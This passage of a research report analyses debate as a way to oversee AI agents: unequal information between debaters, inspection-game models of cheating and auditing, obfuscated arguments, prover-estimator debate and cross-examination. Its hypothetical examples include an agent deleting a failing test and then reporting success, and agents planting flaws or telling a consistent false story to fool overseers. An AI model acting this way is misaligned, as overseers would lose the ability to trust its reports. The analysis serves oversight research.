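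Two further studies suggest that discussion helps when agents have different evidence and share it. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), forecasting agents gained little from discussion when they all had the same evidence, but gained when each had different evidence, much as Young's formula predicts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) is closer to the case where one side knows more. In its main test, teams of five started with zero to three informed agents. In each round, an agent made a public recommendation and could reveal at most one of its findings, while the experimenters separately recorded its private answer. The paper reports that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement to themselves.

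*TRACE* (2026) cites a 1982 result by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that people can talk until they agree without revealing everything they privately know, so agreement between the two sides doesn't prove that they have pooled their knowledge. For example, suppose Alice sees one coin toss and Bob sees another, and the question is whether both coins landed the same way up. Each puts the chance at 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimate. If either had said which side they saw, the other would have known the answer.

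A direct test would require few resources. Experimenters could repeat the QuALITY debates, removing more and more of the story from one debater's copy. They could record accuracy separately for debates in which the honest debater is missing text and those in which the dishonest debater is.

### What copies share and what they do not

People who worry that a debate will be uneven are usually told that both debaters can be copies of one model, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters also see the question, including any large document that comes with it, and either can reveal parts of the document to the judge. Two copies debating a self-contained mathematics problem do begin with the same information.

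The reply is much weaker for an agent that has been working on its own. A model's weights hold what it learned in training, such as chemistry, programming and habits of argument, but not what one copy did this morning. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists several things that an AI agent has and its supervisor may lack, including the text in its context window (the limited span that a model can take into account at once), the results it obtained during a task, and its reasoning before it answered. An opponent can lack all of these too, even if it is a copy of the agent.

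Rauba and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between hidden information, which is about what kind of agent it is, and hidden action, which is what the agent does after receiving the task. A copy of the agent has the same tendencies, so it helps with hidden information but not with hidden action. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, its copy has no evidence of the deletion to show the judge.

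The second copy could repeat the work if it had the same tools. That would often expose a false result, but the second run may also differ from the first because language models make random choices as they write, or because the files have changed since. If the second run fails a test that the first supposedly passed, the first copy can blame chance or a changed file, and the judge needs the original logs to tell who is right.

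*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, an early theoretical paper, assumes that both debaters see the true state of the world. It lists debaters with imperfect information as one natural extension, and considers them especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant somebody would enjoy. The paper leaves lies out of its analysis because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and punish it. An opponent with an incomplete view of the world cannot always point out lies, so the extended model would have to include them.

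### Errors that neither debater notices

Even with equal information, two copies of a model also probably share any false beliefs, so neither will object to them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. It compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

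Using models from different developers may therefore help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. That pair is an extreme case, but the paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

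An opponent can't expose a debater's honest mistake if it holds the same false belief, so an opponent that shares 90% of a debater's false beliefs can expose at most 10% of them. But when a debater lies about something it learned in training, a copy of that debater also knows the truth, and so is well suited to catching the lie. A copy is no better than any other opponent at catching lies about events that only the debater witnessed.

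Goel and colleagues also give some evidence that different knowledge is useful in oversight. They trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy. They note that these correlations do not prove cause. To study debate, they would first need a way to measure similarity in free text.

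Pairing two different models has a drawback of its own, because a judge may prefer the debater that resembles it. In another of their tests, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). They found that all nine judge models tested favoured similar models, even after controlling for accuracy.

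### An opponent who must pay to investigate

A debater that lacks the evidence may be able to look for it, for instance by reading logs or repeating a test. This takes effort, so the debater will do it only if it expects to gain. Economists call this situation an *inspection game*.

Suppose a party gains g by cheating. If it is caught, it loses this gain and pays a penalty P. An investigation exposes a cheat to the judge with probability d, which is the chance of refutation for an opponent who has looked. If the opponent investigates a fraction a of all cases, cheating brings an average of g − a × d × (g + P). Cheating stops paying when the opponent investigates at a rate of at least

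g / (d(g + P)).

With g = 1 and P = 4, the opponent must investigate 20% of cases if d is 1, 40% if d is 0.5, and all of them if d is 0.2. If d is below 0.2, even investigating every case cannot deter cheating.

This is only half of the game, since the opponent must also want to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs it 0.25. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, exposing a cheat turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 4 and is therefore worth 5. The opponent breaks even when the party cheats in a fraction 0.25/(5d) of cases. If the party cheated less than that, the opponent would stop looking, and cheating would pay again. If it cheated more, the opponent would investigate every time. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, at these rates:

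| Chance d that an investigation exposes a cheat | Cases investigated | Cases with cheating | Cases with unexposed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The outcome worsens slowly as d falls to 0.2, then worsens abruptly. The party cheats in about 24% of cases at d = 0.21 and in all cases at 0.19. An overseer who watches d fall gradually as tasks become harder could easily be unprepared for this. The share of cases in which cheating is exposed gives little warning either, because it is small in every row, at between 1% and 4% in the first three and 10% in the last.

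Heavier penalties reduce cheating only if they also give the opponent a stronger incentive to investigate. In the example, raising P from 4 to 9 would halve the rate of cheating at d = 1, because exposing a cheat would then be worth 10 to the opponent instead of 5. If the overseer gives the opponent a fixed reward for each catch, a higher penalty doesn't change the rate of cheating and only makes the opponent investigate less. "Penalty Has No Impact on Crime", a 1990 paper by George Tsebelis, analyzes this kind of game.

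An overseer can do better by fixing the rate of investigation in advance. If the party knows that the opponent will investigate slightly more than 20% of cases, and d is 1, cheating never benefits it and should stop altogether. This policy costs about 0.05 per case. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives such policies for an overseer who commits to them and faces agents that misreport private information. It leaves noisy or partial verification, where d is below 1, for future work.

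### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a training method on the same game. One model, the solver, answers a question or declines to. A second model, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer, and a challenge triggers a more resource-intensive procedure, such as a debate, that settles who is right. Their formula for the rate of auditing matches the one above. In their basic model, too, the solver's rate of misconduct depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose.

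They also allow for a judge who makes mistakes. The formula then replaces d with the chance that the judge condemns a wrong answer minus the chance that the judge condemns a right one. With the same g and P as before, 33% of cases need auditing if the judge condemns 60% of wrong answers and no right ones. If the judge also condemns 20% of right answers, the figure rises to 50%, because a party that may be punished for a right answer has less to lose by cheating.

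Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote Python programs. The other, the auditor, could challenge a program by writing one test that it predicted the program would fail. With one fixed set of rewards, challenges succeeded less often as the solver improved, and partway through training the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of the time. Undetected errors then accounted for most of the failures.

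To fix this, they used a controller that switched among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair did on separate problems. Under this controller, the share of the solver's outputs that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed near 60% under both fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. On a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.8% with the controller and 84.0% under one of the fixed sets.

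The improvement came partly from the solver declining to answer. On the separate problems, it produced fewer correct programs overall than it did under that fixed set, but the problems it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When the team forced it to answer those problems, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% across all problems. The team ran each method only once, so some of the difference between the methods may be due to chance.

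The experiment did not test private information, because the auditor saw the whole problem and program, and real tests determined who was right. The method still worked when the team replaced the auditor with a model less than half the size of the solver, but that tested a gap in capability, not information. The study is better evidence that, as in the inspection game, an opponent who can investigate may stop doing so once it seldom finds anything. An overseer could then mistake the small number of challenges for a sign of good behaviour.

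Agarwal and colleagues propose an as yet untested safeguard in which a judge also reviews a random sample of the answers that the auditor let through. Neither the solver nor the auditor knows in advance which answers the judge will review, and both can be penalized for an error found this way. The auditor could then no longer hide errors by staying silent. The sample doesn't have to be large enough to deter the solver by itself, as long as it keeps the auditor doing its job.

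### Sharing the evidence

The most direct remedy is to give both debaters the same material. For an agent's report, this means the files it read, the commands it ran, their results, and any record of its reasoning. The debate is then the kind that the QuALITY experiments tested, rather than an untested kind. If a single critique provides most of the benefit of debate, as Elasky and colleagues found, an overseer may do better to spend money on giving the critic access to evidence than on more rounds of argument.

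The right to investigate goes further, because the records may not contain the decisive fact. An opponent with this right could repeat a test, search the original data or ask for a file the other side never opened. In the inspection game, better tools lower the cost of inspecting and raise d, and both changes reduce cheating. If the overseer pays for the investigation, the opponent no longer has to weigh its cost against the small chance of finding something.

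Different roles may also suit debaters with unequal knowledge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recommends that one debater propose and defend a solution while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. In the second role, the less informed debater does not have to defend a rival account of events it never saw. The paper also suggests asking both models how likely each step of an argument is to be true. If the model that wrote a report is sure of a step and its opponent is not, the opponent may be missing a fact, so that step is a sensible place to start investigating.

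The findings on private information and shared blind spots favour debates between two different models that have access to the same records. The common proposal is to use copies of one model, with little attention to what each has seen. The conclusion that different models are preferable is an inference from separate studies, and no experiment has compared the two arrangements. The second model must also be able to assess the evidence better than the judge can, which is the condition Elasky and colleagues identified for critics.

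The first debater will still have some private information even if its opponent has full access to the files. Rauba and colleagues point out that a model typically composes its explanation of a decision afterwards, and that future models may reason in an internal form that nobody can read as text. An opponent can use the records to check whether a test ran and what it returned, but will find it much harder to establish whether the first debater believed its own conclusion.

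## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

An opponent who has every file may still be unable to expose a false conclusion. They may be sure it is wrong, perhaps because a simpler argument gives the opposite answer, but not know which step is false. If the judge can check only one step, the opponent's certainty may not help at all. Researchers use the term *obfuscated argument* for a long argument with a false step that nobody can feasibly locate.

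### The physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The debates were about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge had ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time because it was looking for a clear advantage for honesty, not just a statistical edge over a baseline.

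In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, so the team switched to *recursive debate*. Each debater supports an answer with a few smaller claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one of the disputed claims. After several rounds, the judge rules on a single narrow claim, and whoever wins that claim wins the debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording, which the team countered with cross-examination. The team had no solution for arguments too big for either debater to understand.

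One such argument came up in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther, with Elizabeth Barnes arguing both sides. The honest case was that, if no energy is lost to friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, which says that, when no energy is lost, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster at the same height. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make its water squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not say which step was at fault. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

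A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument anyway, but would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other. The team doubted that judges could do this in subjects they don't understand.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument rests on so many substantial claims, some of them false, that it can support almost any conclusion.

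### One false step among many

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. It is "A" if A is false, and "A implies F" if A is true, because F is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then uses other uncertain statements to split each assertion into two more. One of the resulting four is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one of them false.

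Suppose Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge can follow only one branch. At each level, Bob has to guess which part contains the mistake. If Alice arranges the steps in ten groups of ten, he has a 1/10 chance of picking the right group and then a 1/10 chance of picking the right step, so he finds the mistake 1% of the time. Splitting the argument differently changes the number of guesses but not his overall chance of success.

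The chance of refutation is therefore 0.01, even though Bob is certain that the conclusion is false. A claim that starts at even odds and survives such a debate should be given only a 50.3% chance of being true. Bob would need 69 separate debates for an even chance of picking the false step at least once. A penalty could deter Alice only if it were more than 99 times her gain from winning. With a penalty that large, an honest debater would lose on average if judges wrongly rejected more than 1% of true claims. Barnes and Christiano found that judges in the physics debates often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

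The debate about counting primes has the same weakness. That debate works because Bob can count the primes in each half exactly. If both debaters can only estimate the counts for large ranges, Alice can overstate the total slightly and spread the excess over the two halves. Both of her figures then look plausible, and Bob can only guess which half to challenge.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument of this kind, because a sound argument can look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater says that the number has factors, because a standard test shows that it isn't prime, and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but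 would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one step of the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is unclear which.

In this example, the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why errors in the proof would be easy to find and errors in the claims about factors would not. Barnes and Christiano found no such way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in the physics debates. Honest explanations there reached 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and a single error could undermine them too.

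### A flaw its author planted

In all these examples, neither debater knows where the flaw is. But suppose Alice made the number herself by multiplying two large primes, as anyone who creates an RSA key does. Her argument that it has no factors is the same, but she now knows which of her claims is false and Bob doesn't. A programmer who slips one wrong line into a long program has the same advantage over a reviewer. A planted flaw is private information in the strict sense, whereas neither side knows where the flaw is in an ordinary obfuscated argument.

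In a recursive debate where Bob picks the branch, he has a 1% chance of reaching the flaw whether or not Alice knows where it is. If Alice has a say in the choice, a flaw she planted is harder to catch because she can steer away from it, whereas she may stumble into one she doesn't know how to find. To be cautious, the OpenAI team let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue, so an Alice who had planted the flaw could avoid it whenever there was another objection to choose.

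### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the guesswork by giving up recursion. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check, Bob points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater must do work roughly proportional to T log T, while the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

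In the 100-step example, Bob examines all 100 steps and finds the false one. His search doesn't depend on what Alice knows, so the result covers flaws she planted in the reasoning as well as flaws neither debater knew about. But the proof assumes that both debaters can consult the same *oracle*, a source of answers that represents human judgement, search results or measurements. If a step reports a reading that only Alice saw, Bob cannot check it, so the theorem doesn't cover flaws planted in facts that only one side has.

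A second theorem deals with judgements on which people disagree. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters decide, and Alice wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem includes a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which is impractical.

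The other drawback is the work required of Alice. For a large change to a program, she would have to explain why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some knowledge may not fit this format at all. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's confidence often rests on concepts learned from experience, and that justifying these to a layperson would take an enormous argument. They had already concluded in 2020 that debaters with limited computing power can essentially establish only what they could write out in full.

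### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, and they proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims that together should settle it.
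3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can decide directly.

Alice takes points from Bob if she is right about the direction of his error, and takes more if the error is large. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Before the last round, nobody has established the truth, so the protocol checks whether Bob is consistent. If he gives a claim a 90% chance and then gives its parts probabilities that imply the claim is very unlikely, Alice can gain points from the contradiction.

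Suppose for simplicity that Alice presents all 100 steps at once, and that neither side knows which one is false. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 the 99 times out of 100 that the step is true and loses 0.99 the one time it is false, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says that 99% is too high. In older versions of debate, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw, whereas here Alice has to show where his doubts are wrong.

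The calculation changes if Alice planted the flaw, because she can pick the false step, say that Bob's 99% is too high, and gain 0.99. The scoring would reward her for planting a flaw that Bob can't see and then pointing it out. The theorem rules this out by allowing Bob's strategy to use Alice's abilities at every stage.

In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, a reader raised the problem of a planted flaw. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or her context. This no longer holds if she is a very different or stronger model, and any such method needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses the case where neither model knows where the flaw is, and it covers a planted flaw only if Bob has access to what Alice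 knows.

### Arguments that can absorb small errors

An honest Alice can also struggle to defend a true conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob insists that exactly one is false and that it could be any of them. He again gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is nearly right, but his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can say that 99% is too low, but this earns her only 0.01, so Bob faces almost no penalty for rejecting a true conclusion.

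The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the steps cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The paper calls this *ρ-stability*. If Bob's probability for each step is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. So if he rejects a true conclusion outright, he must be off by at least 1/ρ on some step, and Alice can challenge him there.

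The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 120 studies, 80 support the claim, and Bob has to reverse 20 of those to remove the majority. His errors are smallest if he spreads his doubt evenly over the 80, but he is still off by 25% on each, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is not stable in this sense. The table applies the definition to both arguments and to two other cases.

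| Argument for a true conclusion | Smallest error that lets Bob reject it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all of them essential | 1% | 100 |
| A majority of studies, when 50 out of 99 agree | 2% | 50 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds agree | 25% | 4 |
| Three true reasons, any two of which are enough | 67% | 1.5 |

The two middle rows concern the same kind of question, so a developer can't tell from the subject alone whether an argument will be stable. The paper suggests that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

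### What the theorem promises

The main theorem concerns an argument with m levels of subclaims. If the argument is ρ-stable and Alice knows the answer to every subclaim, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(m+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, a well-chosen strategy for Bob can limit her average payoff to about c/ρ^(m+1). Alice therefore does best by being right as often as possible. The upper limit holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can keep an honest Alice from winning but doesn't help a dishonest one.

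Stability also affects how many debates training needs. Suppose Alice splits a claim into three parts and repeats this on every part until she has done six rounds, which gives 729 final claims. If Bob picks branches at random, it would take about 729 debates for him to catch a single flaw. If any two of the three parts are always enough to establish the claim, ρ is 1.5, and the number falls to roughly 1.5⁶, or about 11.

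The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one, because it builds him using the correct answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

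A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. It now defines stability using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the subclaims before it. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use these results. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular setting. This one, written at UK AISI, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper.

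The developer would have to defend four claims: that debate training has nearly reached an equilibrium, that an agent at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. The second claim requires a form of debate that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to provide it. It also assumes that human judgements are reliable enough and that the models don't deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

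They treat stability as a condition for usefulness, not directly for safety, because the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable. The protocol would be of little use if this happened on many important questions. The published theorem gives a weaker warning than "no answer" suggests, because the developer can tell from a low average payoff that training has failed, but not which answers are unreliable.

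A greater difficulty is that sabotaged research usually doesn't fit Buhl and colleagues' definition of an obfuscated argument, which is one whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. An agent that sabotages research usually knows what it has done, because it planted the flaw itself. The safety case therefore also depends on the second debater being able to see the agent's work.

### Criticism and tests

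In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes praised the theory but did not think it solved the examples that first revealed the problem. In those examples, both sides could have long arguments in which every step mattered. The aim was to tell the sound arguments from the unsound ones, but prover-estimator debate rejects both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice.

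Barnes was more hopeful that honest debaters can often avoid fragile arguments. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible in the 2025 version of the protocol. They left open whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

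The first attempt to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. The estimator learned directly from correct verdicts on subclaims, supplied by stronger models, which should have made its task easier than in the real protocol. Even so, the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50% although it had the story, and the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original question.

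Guan and Hou blame their results on a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but they don't regard the results as a refutation. The evidence for a structural cause is weak, because models this small may be unable to play the game. The largest model trained for only 120 rounds. The study also used shallow debates and did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it provides little evidence on whether the protocol defeats them.

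Another response is to do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In their method, a single prover supplies the facts or human judgements that a computation needs, and a verifier can look up a small number of them. The method works for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the prover's answers are wrong. Suppose errors in up to 10% of the answers cannot change the conclusion. If the prover's conclusion is false, more than 10% of its answers must be wrong, and 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The prover must commit to its answers before it learns which ones will be checked, so it gains nothing from knowing where the errors are. For robust computations, the method therefore handles planted flaws without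 an opponent who knows what the prover knows.

A method with a single prover cannot help with an argument that has one false step in 100, which still needs an opponent who can find that step. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that relies on an outside source of answers. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all.

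## Cross-examination of the better-informed side

An opponent who cannot check everything a debater says can ask the debater about it. This helps only if the answers commit the debater to something, and in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, they often did not. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what this meant and replied with a different question.

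### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues let each debater question earlier copies of the other. A debater can choose any passage the opponent has written and question a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote that passage. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can put the same question to about ten such copies and show the judge whichever answer helps most. The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that the debater quotes.

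In the write-up's worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To reach five, the debater adds two primes "between 5 and 10" to the three up to 5. The count of two is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the interval is 7.

Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can say that "between" includes 5 if the opponent disputes the count, and that it doesn't if the opponent objects that the groups overlap. Cross-examination puts the question to an earlier copy of the debater, which hasn't seen the objection. In the example, the copy says that the interval starts above 5, so the honest debater disputes the count and wins. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead. Contradictory answers from different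 copies don't help the dishonest debater either, because the honest debater can show the judge both. If each copy picked a meaning at random, ten copies would all agree only 0.2% of the time.

Such ambiguity is harder to deal with in physics. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not, and the water spills over only if they do. Honest debaters could not reliably explain this switch in meaning in the few words they had. With cross-examination, they can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater whether "iceberg" meant the ice alone or the ice and air together.

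A copy can also refuse to commit, for instance by calling the question badly framed. Barnes and colleagues replied that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later, since the opponent can show the refusal to the judge. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

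### Why separation matters

In complexity theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Roughly, NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time but may be exponentially long, far too long for a judge to read.

An invented example shows where the extra power comes from. A witness claims it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A short program describes the map, which has too many countries to list. The judge can ask for the colours of a few countries, but a witness with no valid colouring can make up colours as it goes, keeping them consistent with its earlier answers.

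Suppose the judge asks one copy of the witness for the colours of two neighbours and another copy for the colour of one of them. Neither copy knows the other's question. To be sure their answers match, both must answer from the same fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives at least two neighbours the same colour, and a question about those two will expose it. If the copies could talk to each other, they could make up colours to fit the questions, as a single witness can.

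A judge who picked pairs of neighbouring countries at random on a map this large would almost never find the faulty pair. In a debate, the opponent picks the pair, which requires knowing how the witness would colour every country. The argument by Barnes and colleagues therefore relies on both debaters being copies with the same knowledge, so that an honest debater can predict the dishonest one's answers and choose the question that exposes the faulty pair.

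Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this work also assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether a dishonest debater would have an advantage when both debaters have limits. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks oversight schemes by the problems they can settle, likewise assumes optimal play, which training may not come close to achieving. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater does better if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent, which is also a copy, cannot.

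### Catching honest mistakes

Experiments in which language models question one another support the idea that a model's false claims tend to conflict with its other statements. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model made a factual claim and another questioned the first for up to five rounds before accepting or rejecting the claim. In the paper's example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but when the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the same model answers Hymenaeus.

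With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over repeated examinations, the method caught 80.8% of false answers to a set of trivia questions, and 84.5% of the answers it rejected were false. Asking the model if it was sure caught 17.9%. Since ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, these figures imply that, out of 1,000 answers, the examiner would catch 184 of the 228 false ones and wrongly reject 34 of the 772 true ones. Of the answers it accepted, 94% would be right.

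In this report's terms, the chance of refutation was about 0.8, but the conditions were favourable. The models were early ones, and the questioned model was not rewarded for avoiding refutation and usually had no information to conceal. The contradictions appeared because the model had the right answer stored and gave it when the examiner phrased the question differently.

Other methods test consistency more directly. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a model that reads another model's explanation of an answer, writes yes-or-no questions about it, and works out which replies would fit the explanation. Any other reply from the explaining model counts as an inconsistency. This can show that an explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour, but a false explanation can still fit every reply.

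### A consistent false story

In the map example, every complete account of a false claim contains a contradiction, but a false account of an event can be consistent. Suppose an AI agent runs a test, sees it fail and deletes the result. It can then say that it never ran the test without changing anything else in its report. An opponent could question a thousand copies of the agent about the test without finding a contradiction.

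Separating copies of the agent does not help if they already share the story. Copies saved after the agent decided what to say have the story in their context. Copies saved earlier may still invent the same one because they have the same weights, whereas two human accomplices have to agree on a story before the police separate them.

The examiner must also know what to ask. The better-informed side can prepare a "no" to a general question such as "Did you run any tests that you left out?" A specific question such as "What did the test at 14:05 return?" is much harder to evade, but the examiner can ask it only if they know that a test took place at 14:05. An examiner who knows no more than the judge can ask only general questions.

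Defenders of cross-examination reply that honesty has a lasting advantage. An honest witness answers every question from what it believes, so its answers are consistent across contexts. A liar must track which answers the lie requires, and its copies must do this without consulting one another. An inventor selling a perpetual motion machine, for example, might admit in an unrelated conversation that such machines are impossible.

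This reply holds when the lie conflicts with something the witness would say elsewhere, or when the questions go beyond the story it has prepared. Suppose two copies have to invent ten details and agree on each with probability m. The examiner finds at least one contradiction with probability 1 − m¹⁰, which is 89% if m is 0.8 but only 10% if m is 0.99. Copies of one model may well invent the same details. Honest copies can also differ by accident, for instance by rounding a figure differently. If honest and lying copies both agree on each detail 99% of the time, both will contradict themselves in 10% of examinations, and the judge can't use a contradiction to tell who is lying.

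The reply also assumes that the debater with the false answer knows it is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it and argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the truth. That debater's answers would be consistent without any coordination. A debater assigned the right answer might not believe it, and cross-examination could make that debater look like the liar.

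### Choosing when to save the copy

Barnes and colleagues save the copy of the debater just after it writes the disputed passage. When an agent is reporting on its own work, an earlier copy may be more useful because it contains less of the agent's account of that work.

| When the overseer saves the copy | What the copy knows | What questions might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The plan, but no results | A standard of success that the agent later changed |
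| After the work, before the report | The results, but not how the report will present them | Results that the report leaves out |
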